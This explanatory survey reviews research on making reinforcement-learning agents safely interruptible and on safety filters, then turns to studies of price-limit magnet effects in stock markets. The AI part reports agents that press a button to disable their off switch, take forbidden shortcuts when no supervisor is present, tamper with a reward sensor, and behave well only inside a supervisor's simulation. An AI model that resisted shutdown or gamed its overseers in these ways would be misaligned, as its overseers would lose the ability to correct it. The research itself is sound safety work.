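The rule assumes that the agent can expect nothing better from continuing. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and a goal worth 50 is 20 steps away, continuing is worth 30, so the agent has no reason to accept a penalty for terminating. But an agent early in training may not have found the goal. It has learned only that long episodes accumulate penalties, so it may learn to end them quickly and never find the goal. The reward can therefore give an untrained agent the wrong incentive even if it works for a skilled one. Case reports from games include agents that end episodes early.

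Positive rewards at every step reverse the incentive. An agent that gains 1 point per step loses 50 points by stopping with 50 steps left, so it will avoid a stop that carries no penalty, even one its designer wants. Hamilton and colleagues' bonus of 5 points per step suited the pendulum task because ending the episode there always meant failure.

### Learning as if no interruption will happen again

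One way to prevent both responses is to keep the agent from learning anything about interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the idea with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

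The same thing happens if a rain sensor shuts the robot down. Orseau and Armstrong's framework covers automatic triggers as well as human ones. An interruption consists of a rule I for whether the situation calls for one, a probability θ that it takes effect, and an interruption policy that determines the robot's actions if it does. The robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. The framework counts the imposed actions as the robot's own behaviour, so the task stays the same.

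An agent is *safely interruptible* if, no matter how often it has been interrupted, it eventually acts as though it will never be interrupted again, so it neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. The warehouse robot would keep going outside, even though its owners would keep carrying it in. It would earn 0.5 per outdoor job when it could have earned 0.6 indoors, so by design it does not maximise the reward it actually receives.

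Orseau and Armstrong prove by example that a reward-maximising agent can fail the test. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step on a path where interruptions may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying put is worth 1.8 and the other path is worth 2 if nothing interrupts it. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, that path is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent stays put and is never interrupted again.

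Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, passes the test. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

where r is the reward just received and γ the discount factor. The target uses the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one. A related algorithm called Sarsa instead uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. A forced bad action lowers Sarsa's estimate of the steps leading up to it, so Sarsa learns to keep away. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and Sarsa is not. They also give a modified Sarsa that passes, because its target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

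*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) extends its result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent is also safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. No one can build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist shutdown. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the problem for several agents that learn separately.

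The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a fully effective interruption prevents. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise slowly, for example as 1 − 1/log t after t steps. On that schedule, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. That failure rate is too high when a failed interruption means a collision, though it is tolerable when the robot only gets wet.

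A filter that never fails can leave the delivery robot still trying to drive on at the dangerous bend. Suppose the robot can brake there itself, and the filter brakes whenever the robot doesn't. The robot learns that braking leads to a return of 9, but it never experiences a crash, so its estimate of the return from driving on stays at its initial value. If that value was 0, the robot learns to brake, but if it was 15, the robot will keep proposing to drive on and the filter will keep overriding it. In a neural network, estimates for other situations could shift this one, but whichever value it started with, the robot has seen no evidence that driving on is dangerous.

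Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly over policies can also be made safely interruptible. They also point out that ignoring interruptions is sometimes wrong. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., its owner wants it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that expects no further interruptions has no reason to do so.

### Which objectives respond to an override

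Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any situation in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, specifies the states, the actions, the rewards, and how each action changes the state. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action version adds one element:

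P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

This can describe a safety filter, an off switch or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy π, it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions can yield different policies once something modifies the agent's actions, and they compare three kinds of objective.

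Direct reward maximisation searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. The score includes the effect of every override, so the search adapts to overrides without needing any separate information about them. For the delivery robot, it would select the fast route with a reliable fallback, which scores 9.6.

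Q-learning has a different objective, Bellman optimality, which requires each action's value to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Overrides affect which actions the learner observes, but not the values that satisfy this equation, because the equation does not include the probability of an override. If the learner observes every action in every state often enough, it therefore converges to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides.

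Sarsa uses the third kind of objective, the policy value objective, which is based on the next action under the current policy instead of the best one. When overrides are possible, the next action could mean the one the policy would choose or the one that actually occurs. Langlois and Everitt call these two versions virtual and empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but chooses its current action as if it won't be overridden. In some environments, no policy satisfies the empirical objective.

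Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can try to escape an override that lowers its reward. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the agent gains by moving to states where overrides restrict it less, such as by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it gains by choosing its current action, or the structure of its policy, so that the override isn't triggered. For example, it might propose actions that barely satisfy a constraint, or have a policy that only appears easy for a supervisor to interpret.

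| Algorithm | What it optimises | Incentive to move where overrides are weaker | Incentive to shape its policy to get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Total reward received | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Policy value, using the action the policy would choose | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Policy value, using the executed action | Yes | No |

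The word "adversarial" fits overrides that reduce the agent's reward. The same sensitivity that lets an algorithm learn to avoid such an override, for example an off switch, can also lead it to rely on one that helps, as the delivery robot's fallback does.

In a small test with three options, which gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the environment favoured whichever options the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy, which maximises reward directly, proposed the worst option 65% of the time and the best 2% of the time, and averaged 0.55. It found this policy from scores alone, without a model of the rule.

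Langlois and Everitt also ran REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly to raise the reward. It averaged −0.54 and behaved unlike any of the other algorithms, and they leave a full explanation to later work. This gap is significant because many widely used training methods are policy gradient methods.

### Off switches and whisky

The best-known tests of these ideas use small simulated worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the Off-Switch world, the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 at the goal, and has at most 100 steps. The shorter route to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, while it keeps losing points. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption.

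Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. The direct route returns 42 half the time and −100 otherwise, for an average of −29. The detour always returns 38. Much of the difference comes from the points the agent loses while it waits. If the interruption instead ended the episode at once, four steps in, the direct route would average 19, still well below the detour's 38.

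The designer could remove the incentive completely by giving the agent the reward it loses when interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong credit an earlier proposal of this kind to Armstrong. In the example, the agent would receive 46 points on interruption, the amount it would have earned from that cell onward. The direct route would then return 42 points whether or not the agent was interrupted, and the detour would waste 4 points. The compensation has to be accurate, because an agent that received 60 points would have a reason to seek the interruption.

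Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But this result required a change to Rainbow's code. When the agent chose to move left and the interruption made it move up into a wall instead, the learner had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the estimated value of moving left would have dropped, because the agent so often failed to advance, and the detour to the button would have become attractive.

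The Whisky-Gold world tests whether an agent will damage itself. Reaching the gold earns a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and a flask of whisky worth 5 stands on the way. If the agent drinks the whisky, most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold, so the sensible policy is to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms in both worlds, 15 times each. They slightly altered the Off-Switch layout and used a smaller whisky grid where the random moves tended to lead away from the gold.

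| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds. Those that left the off switch alone also ignored the damage they were doing to themselves, because they plan as if their chosen actions will always be carried out. The results match the theory, although virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies in the Off-Switch world, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. Small worlds like these can confirm how an objective works but are weak evidence about how large networks behave in complicated settings.

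A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by recording the executed action when the off switch overrides the agent and the proposed action when the whisky does. A learner that records the proposed action treats the override as part of how the environment responds, so a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the override depends on the action proposed at that moment, and not on the rest of the policy. The designer must also know in advance which events count as legitimate control and which as damage.

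A routine engineering choice can also change the outcome. Rainbow normally updates its estimates from several consecutive rewards, which speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because with three-step updates the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those updates include rewards that follow forced actions, so the estimates include information about overrides. By the same reasoning, an engineer who turned the feature on to save training time might also make an agent more sensitive to its off switch.

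An agent that is indifferent to overrides can still exploit other parts of a safety system. In another of the gridworlds, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that appears watered, and can enter a cell that makes every plant appear watered. Rainbow, which had left the off switch alone, learned to use that cell. It also learned to take a forbidden shortcut only in episodes when no supervisor was present to punish it. Similarly, a learner that is indifferent to a filter's corrections could still learn to corrupt the sensor that the filter relies on, or to behave differently when the filter is off.

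In a further test by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor decides whether to intervene by checking the agent's policy in simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and badly outside it, and earned the highest reward. Q-learning kept misbehaving where the supervisor could see it, which kept triggering the intervention. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the objective.

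### The guarantee for a perfect filter

A designer does not always have to choose between an agent that ignores its filter and one that exploits it. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that, under strong conditions, an agent can adapt fully to a filter without any loss of safety or performance. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it always keeps the system in the set of permanently safe states and never intervenes unnecessarily. Training must start inside that set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the filter nor the environment may change over time.

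Under these conditions, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever actions it proposes. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place, provided its other requirements, such as enough exploration, are still met. If the trained policy's return is within some margin of the best available in the filtered environment, then the actions it executes earn a return within the same margin of the best that any always-safe policy could earn.

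A perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in every state, so the two problems have the same optimal values. Q-learning takes the filter into account in this setting because the learner records the action it proposed and treats the correction as part of the environment.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will trigger the filter less often. Suppose the delivery robot can brake for itself at the bend, and the filter brakes perfectly whenever it doesn't. The best safe policy takes the fast route, brakes when necessary and averages 9.6. A policy that never brakes and relies on the filter on 40% of its trips also averages 9.6, so the two are equally good under the theorem. The guarantee requires the same filter in deployment because, without it, the second policy would not brake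 when necessary.

The theorem's premise allows no crashes, so the example violates it whenever q is below 1. At 80% reliability, 8% of fast trips end in a crash. No action on the fast route can rule out a crash, so the whole route lies outside the safe set. A perfect filter would act at the fork and send the robot down the careful route for a return of 7, the best any always-safe policy can earn. The actual fallback acts only at the bend, when a crash is already possible.

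The learning algorithm may still converge, because an environment with a faulty fallback is as stable as one with a perfect fallback. If it does, it converges to the fast route, because the reward favours that route. More training or a better algorithm would only make the agent learn the route more reliably. To prevent this, the designer has to move the trigger, improve the fallback or change the reward.

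A filter can also be too strict. If the fallback always worked but a cautious designer blocked the fast route anyway, the robot would be safe but would earn 7 instead of 9.6. Oh and colleagues' result implies that this loss comes from the filter's strictness, not from filtering itself.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car on two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it earned more for circling quickly inside a walled area. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a standstill. With this filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the current state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter.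 Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

The simulation-based filter could offer a guarantee because a stationary car is safe in these tasks. A designer who can identify such a safe state has a definite condition to check, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. Neither violation count shows how the policy would behave without its filter.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to games between two robots, in which a robot loses immediately if it breaks a safety rule. Each robot can therefore gain by provoking the other into a violation. In a collision, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault. If both robots train and play behind perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to a different safe strategy. The result does not cover an opponent that risks a violation for a better chance of winning.

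## Statistical studies of halts and price limits in single securities

In theory, a threshold can either attract prices (the "magnet effect") or hold them back, so researchers have searched trading records for both effects. Most examine single securities, because market-wide halts are rare and individual stocks reach their limits often. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies with conflicting results, of which 21 report a magnet effect and 12 do not. The findings depend heavily on how well each study separates the threshold's effect from that of whatever was already moving the price.

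### Signs of a rush, and how they can mislead

If traders hurry to sell before a halt, sell orders should arrive faster as the price falls toward the threshold. Some sellers should replace their limit orders with market orders, and would-be buyers may withdraw. Returns should then accelerate and volatility rise. Under the holding-back effect, trading should instead become calmer and less aggressive near the threshold.

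The main difficulty in these studies is that a stock reaches a limit only if something moves its price a long way. News of a failed drug trial makes people sell quickly whether or not there is a limit at 10%. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that the median volatility of Nasdaq stocks rose about tenfold around a trading pause, but a stock whose price has just moved 5% or 10% in five minutes would be volatile under any rule.

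The way a researcher selects events can also produce acceleration by chance alone. Suppose a price moves at random, with no trend, and a researcher collects every occasion when it reached some threshold and then looks backwards. If the price had plenty of time to get there, its average distance from the threshold s minutes before the hit is about

1.6 × σ × √s

where σ is the volatility over one minute. With a daily volatility of 3%, σ is about 0.15%. The average price is then 1.33% from the threshold half an hour before the hit, 0.77% away ten minutes before, and 0.24% away one minute before. It moves about 0.03 percentage points a minute at first and 0.24 points in the last minute, although the threshold has no influence on it. The apparent acceleration arises because the sample leaves out every occasion when the price came close and turned back.

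### Daily limits in Taiwan, Korea and Thailand

Cho and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, modelled the five-minute returns of 345 Taiwanese stocks from January 1998 to March 1999, when a price could move at most 7% from the previous close. Their model predicts each return from the previous three and lets volatility depend on its own recent level, so they could test whether returns near a limit were larger than ordinary momentum would explain. They found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, and they considered the effect economically as well as statistically significant. They found only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower limit.

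A model like this assumes that momentum works the same way on quiet days as on days with major news. If traders need an hour to absorb important news, returns will continue in the same direction at any price level, and the model's estimate of the limit's effect may include some of that momentum.

Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, looked instead at individual trades in 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000. They fitted a logit model to estimate how various conditions change the odds that the next price change is upward or downward. After allowing for other features of trading, they found that a further rise became significantly more likely near the upper limit, and a further fall more likely near the lower one. The model also let them estimate how close to a limit the price must be before the effect begins.

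The Korean exchange offers a rarer kind of evidence because it changed its price limit, which was 12% until 6 December 1998 and 15% afterwards. *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005) covers 385 stocks that hit the limit 3,460 times between September 1998 and March 1999. Du and colleagues measured returns, trading volume, volatility, order flow and the share of market orders over the ten three-minute intervals before each hit. They then fitted a quadratic curve to each measure and treated upward curvature as evidence of a magnet effect. All five curves bent upward, and they rose faster under the 12% limit than under the 15% limit. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar curve for market-wide halts.

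Du and colleagues started from limit hits and looked back at the returns before them, so selection could explain some of the bend in returns. For comparison, they examined periods when the same companies did not reach a limit, and other companies at the same time of day, and found no magnet effect in either group. However, these comparisons did not include price moves of the same size, so they cannot show what a 15% move looks like without a limit. Du and colleagues also found no magnet effect on Nasdaq, which had no price limits at the time. This comparison is more informative, though Korean and American markets differ in many other ways.

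The change of limit would be stronger evidence if the Korean exchange had not also lengthened its morning session by an hour and ended Saturday trading on the same day. The market was also rising fast, by 66% before the change and by another 20% after it. The steeper curves under the tighter limit fit a magnet effect, but they could also reflect more excited investors.

In Korea too, the upper limit produced a stronger response than the lower one, with more trading and a higher share of market orders. In Thailand, *The magnet effect of price limits* (Boonyasitphawee, 2020) used a model similar to the one from Taiwan and found a strong effect at the upper limit, but found an effect at the lower limit only in some kinds of stock.

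This asymmetry does not fit well with the theory that traders hurry because they fear being locked in. That fear should be greatest when prices are falling, since a shareholder who cannot sell may lose a lot of money, while someone who cannot buy a rising stock only misses a gain. Some people must buy by a deadline, for example to close a short position, but a stronger effect at the upper limit suggests that many traders are chasing gains, and some may want the price to reach the limit.

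### Why studies of Chinese stocks disagree

Ordinary Chinese shares had a 10% price limit throughout the 2000s, and researchers have reported both a magnet effect and its opposite from the same years of data. In *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) examined all such shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011. They counted 62,346 cases of a stock reaching its upper limit on a given day and 44,216 of a stock reaching its lower limit. They left out cases where the price opened at the limit, because these have no movement toward the limit to study.

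They divided the range from 5% to 10% into ten steps of half a percentage point and measured how long the price took to cross each step. Prices generally slowed as they approached the limit, but in bull markets, rising prices kept roughly the same speed until they were up 9%.

This measure avoids the selection problem better than counting minutes backwards from the hit. A price that moves at random takes the same time on average to cross each half-point step, even in a sample of prices that all reached the limit. Time of day may still explain part of the slowdown, because trading is usually most hectic in the morning and a price crosses the 5% mark before the 9% mark.

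Wan and colleagues also found that over the last 100 trades before each hit, the average price change per trade grew faster and faster until just before the end, then dropped sharply. A researcher looking only at these trades could have reported a magnet effect with a brief pause at the end. The two results do not contradict each other, because the measures cover different stretches of the approach and one counts minutes while the other counts trades.

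In a later paper, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran a separate logit regression for each of 85,725 cases of a stock reaching a limit. They found that on days when a stock reached its upper limit, the odds of another upward move fell by an average of 23% to 24% after a trade that raised the price by 0.1%. Downward moves showed a similar pattern on days when a stock reached its lower limit, with falls of 19% to 21%. They concluded that the limit cools the market.

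Most of the reported cooling would probably occur without a limit, because these percentages describe the response to the previous trade, not to the distance from the limit. In any market, trades alternate between the higher price that sellers ask and the lower price that buyers offer, so a small rise often precedes a small fall. A limit should have more effect as the price approaches it, but the estimated fall in the odds barely changed with distance. In bull markets, it was 21.0% once a stock was up by 5% and 22.6% once it was up by 9%. In the other three combinations of limit and market trend, the estimates at 5% and 9% differed by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

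#### Traders who want to reach the limit

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior*, used records of individual accounts on China's Shenzhen exchange to study who trades when a stock hits its price limit. Large investors tended to buy on the day a stock reached its 10% upper limit and sell the next day. The more they bought, the more the price later fell back. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, which summarises the research, describes a popular strategy in which speculators push a stock up to its limit and profit by selling it the next day. Regulators have found this strategy in enforcement cases.

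The limit helps the strategy because it leaves some demand unsatisfied and draws attention to the stock. Someone who wants to buy at 12% above yesterday's close can't do so until tomorrow. In the data of Wan and colleagues, stocks that closed at their upper limit opened higher the next trading day 79% of the time. They mention that Chinese traders call people who push prices to the upper limit the "dare-to-die corps", and suggest that such traders help explain why rising prices did not slow down earlier in bull markets.

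This trading is closer to deliberate exploitation of a trigger than the behavior in the lock-in theory, where traders set off the halt while trying to escape it. The account records alone do not prove intent, since an investor could buy a rising stock and sell it a day later without trying to reach the limit. But the later price falls suggest that the large investors' buying pushed prices too high, and the enforcement cases show that some traders aim for the limit. Sifat and Mohamad cite a 2003 study by McDonald and Michayluk that found suspicious trading near the thresholds in the French market, so the hazard is not confined to China.

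### Short interruptions and hidden thresholds in Europe

A trader who fails to sell before a daily limit may be stuck until the next morning, but a European volatility interruption usually lasts only minutes, so traders should have less incentive to hurry. Under the Spanish rules, large price moves trigger a short auction. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect in Spanish stocks from 2001 to 2006, according to Sifat and Mohamad. Abad and Pascual used seemingly unrelated regression, which estimates several equations together and allows for shocks that affect all of them at once.

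*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) used the same technique to study 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European venues between 2011 and 2015. Trading activity, volatility and order aggressiveness all gradually declined as prices approached the threshold. Falling prices even began to recover before the interruption. The pattern was the same at different levels of high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The choice of events probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because looking backwards from each interruption tends to create the appearance of acceleration.

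Clapham also compared thresholds that the exchange disclosed with ones it kept secret. If traders slow down to avoid a threshold, they should slow down less when they do not know exactly where it is. The slowdown appeared in both cases. This is evidence against a magnet effect, but it also makes deliberate restraint a less convincing explanation. Perhaps a sharp fall attracts buyers who think the stock has become cheap, and their buying slows the fall wherever the threshold is.

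Traders may also be able to guess a secret threshold from earlier interruptions, in which case the two groups differ less than the rules suggest. With only two venues, other differences between them could also hide an effect of disclosure. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the European regulator ESMA, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) found no clear evidence in existing research on whether disclosure makes markets more or less stable. They point out that published rules can encourage traders to rush, but that uncertainty about how long an interruption will last can discourage people from offering to trade.

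The choice of reference price could matter more than disclosure. The cascade of early selling in the lock-in theory needs a threshold that stays fixed as the price approaches it, such as a daily limit or other static trigger. Many European interruptions instead use a dynamic reference, such as the last trade. If such a trigger is 3% below the last price, a hundred small sales that each lower the price by 0.05% still leave it 3% away, because it moves down with every trade.

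### American trading pauses since 2010

US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for single stocks in June 2010, after prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May. Researchers can therefore compare price moves before and after the rule. Markets also change for other reasons, so researchers often use a difference-in-differences design. If violent price moves became 40% rarer in stocks under the new rule and 25% rarer in other stocks, a researcher would attribute only the difference of 15 percentage points to the rule.

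*Prices and price limits* (Brogaard and Roshak, 2016) studies the 2,000 largest US stocks, using stocks not yet under the price-limit rule as the control group. According to Sifat and Mohamad, the results support the holding-back effect. Hautsch and Horvath, who describe an earlier version of the paper, report that pauses made extreme price moves smaller but kept prices from fully adjusting to news.

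The underreaction is better evidence than the smaller extreme moves that traders change their behaviour before a pause. Pauses could make extreme moves smaller just by cutting them off, even if nobody behaved differently beforehand. But if informed traders hold back, prices should also respond too little to news, and Brogaard and Roshak found that they do. Their result suggests that a calmer market near the threshold can come with less accurate prices.

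Hautsch and Horvath used a different control group, taken from a period with no pause rule. Nasdaq stocks had 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, of which 195 had enough trading before and after to analyse. The control group was 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when the same stocks had moved more than 5% in five minutes. Average spreads, volume and volatility did not differ significantly between the two periods.

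| Measure before the pause | Difference from similar price moves before the rule existed |
|---|---|
| Volatility | Significantly higher during the last 30 minutes |
| Trading volume | Rises from about 20 minutes before, to about twice the level |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | About 10% wider from around 45 minutes before |
| Orders waiting near the best prices | About 25% more |

Higher volatility and volume fit the magnet effect, and Hautsch and Horvath interpret them that way. The increase in orders in the last row fits it less well, because traders who feared being locked in would be expected to withdraw their orders. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that people who offer to trade against a price move feel safer when they know that a pause will protect them if the move goes too far. Part of the increase may be simpler to explain, since a wider gap between prices can concentrate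 orders at the best prices. Still, some traders may rush to trade while others supply more orders, so the market as a whole can't be classified simply as showing a magnet effect or not.

The timing is also puzzling because these pauses depended on the price over the previous five minutes, so traders had no fixed threshold to approach 45 minutes beforehand. They might have expected a pause at some point because the stock was already turbulent. Or the stocks that paused might have been in more trouble than the control stocks. Until April 2013, a pause required a 10% move within five minutes, whereas the control events needed only 5%. Larger moves usually come with more volatility and trading, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the rule.

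In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee that oversees the current US rule concludes that the evidence for 2025 does not call for recalibrating the price bands, though it is working on bands for overnight trading.

### What a count of 33 studies can settle

If the 33 studies in Sifat and Mohamad's survey were 33 independent tests of the same thing, a score of 21 to 12 would favour the magnet effect. They are not, as the score changes when they are sorted by device and market:

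| What the studies examine | Magnet effect | No magnet effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks with daily price limits, outside China | 12 | 2 |
| Stocks with daily price limits, in China | 3 | 4 |
| Short pauses or auctions in single stocks | 2 | 2 |
| Futures and commodities | 2 | 3 |
| Market-wide halts | 2 | 1 |

The sorting is approximate, because some exchanges combine limits with halts or changed their rules during the period studied. Almost all studies of daily limits outside China report a magnet effect, while studies of short interruptions are evenly divided. This would fit with traders hurrying more when they risk being stuck in a position overnight. But exchanges that use daily limits are mostly in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and often have many small investors, so we cannot tell from the table whether the difference is due to the device or the market.

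Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found no magnet effect in Japanese stock index futures in Osaka. Du and colleagues report that Berkman and Steenbeek attributed this to close links with a market in Singapore that traded the same contract. A trader who can sell in Singapore has less reason to rush to sell in Osaka before prices reach the limit. Arak and Cook (1997) studied US Treasury bond futures on mornings after a large overnight price change. Prices tended to reverse, and the reversal depended on how close they were to the limit, which suggests that the limit mildly held prices back.

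Results can depend on method even within one market. Sifat and Mohamad list two studies that used intraday prices of Shanghai and Shenzhen stocks from 2000 to 2011. Wu and colleagues (2017) used linear regression and reported a magnet effect, while Wan and colleagues used logit regressions and reported cooling. Since the market, the rule and the years were the same, the difference must come from what they measured and how they analysed it.

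The 33 studies report a magnet effect at similar rates whether they used end-of-day or intraday prices, so poor data probably do not explain the disagreement. The effect appears in seven of the 12 studies that used only end-of-day prices and in 14 of the 21 that used intraday data. End-of-day prices cannot show how trading changed in the last few minutes before a hit, but better data do not help much if a study has no good estimate of what would have happened without the limit. As Sifat and Mohamad point out, some researchers use near misses or similar price moves for this comparison, but these often leave too much uncertainty to detect a modest effect.

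The count also hides differences between results. A "no" can mean that researchers found the opposite effect or no effect. The survey's table lists a study of Malaysian stocks by Sifat, Mohamad and Hamid (2019) as a "yes", but its text describes the study as evidence of a moderate holding-back effect. The table omits Brogaard and Roshak's paper, which had a control group and found a holding-back effect. A "yes" also gives little indication of the effect's size. In *Trading aggression when price limit hits are imminent* (2018), Sifat and Mohamad found a moderate magnet effect in most Malaysian stocks even though the limit was 30%. A stock that approaches such a wide limit has usually had extraordinary news, so the effect of the limit is especially hard to isolate.

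### Different thresholds on the same exchange

*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) studies pauses without comparing different years or countries. The Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its pause thresholds in yen. A threshold of 30 yen would be 3% of the price of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% for a 1,500-yen share, so the same percentage move can pause one stock and not the other. The paper uses this difference as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the chance of a pause but should not otherwise affect how the stock trades.

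Kasahara and Yamada applied the method to the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo exchange from 2014 to 2021. After a pause, volatility was lower and the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower than they would have been without one. The benefits were smaller for very volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was down. Hautsch and Horvath had found the opposite on Nasdaq, where volatility was twice as high as in the control group for about half an hour after trading resumed. Kasahara and Yamada argue that changes between 2009 and 2014, such as the growth of high-frequency trading, could have distorted the Nasdaq comparison. The rules also differ, since a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, while an American one lasts five minutes.

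The Tokyo results concern what happens after a pause and do not test for a magnet effect. Most of the pauses (77,528) occurred at the morning opening, before any trading could move prices toward a threshold. Tokyo's daily price limits could allow such a test because they are set in yen and stay fixed all day. A 300-yen limit, for example, is 30% for a 1,000-yen share and 20% for a 1,500-yen share. If both shares are up 18% on similar news, the more expensive one is two percentage points from its limit and the cheaper one is twelve. If buyers consistently rushed into the more expensive share and not the cheaper one, the limit would be the most likely reason.

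## Market-wide halts in New York in 1997, China in 2016 and worldwide in 2020

A speculator with enough money can push one stock to its price limit, but can hardly do the same to an index of hundreds of large companies. So if the threshold for a market-wide halt attracts prices, many traders must be reacting to it at once. These halts are so rare that the evidence on whether traders react this way comes from only a few days of trading.

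### New York, 27 October 1997

The first American rule set its thresholds in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. In 1988 the two thresholds equaled falls of about 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose much faster than the exchanges raised the thresholds, and by October 1997 the first one, 350 points, was a fall of only 4.5%. A fall of 350 points stopped trading for 30 minutes, and a fall of 550 points stopped it for an hour.

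Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) reconstructed the afternoon of the 1997 halts in New York. The group brings together the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:59 p.m. | The Dow came within seven points of the first threshold, then recovered about 70 points by 2:10 |
| 2:36 p.m. | The Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped |
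| 3:06 p.m. | Trading resumed |
| 3:30 p.m. | The Dow was down 550 points, and the hour-long halt ended the day's trading 30 minutes early |

The Dow finished the day down 7.2%. The next morning it fell another 2.6%, then rallied to close up 4.7%.

The first threshold stopped trading for half an hour, and the second stopped it until the next morning. If traders hurry because they fear being locked in, they should have hurried more as the market neared the second threshold.

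Prices fit this prediction. S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.01% a minute until 1:03 p.m., by 0.03% a minute from then until just before the first halt, and by 0.10% a minute between the reopening and the second halt. In that last period, the average gap between buying and selling prices was 50% wider than on 23 October, the staff's comparison day. The staff concluded that the first threshold had no clear magnet effect and that the second seemed to have some.

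The staff also gave reasons for doubt. After the reopening, the steepest one-minute falls came around 3:12, 3:14 and 3:24 to 3:25, and the decline eased just before 3:30, when a rush to sell should have peaked. The market was already volatile, so it might have fallen as fast without a second threshold. They thought a single event could not settle the question.

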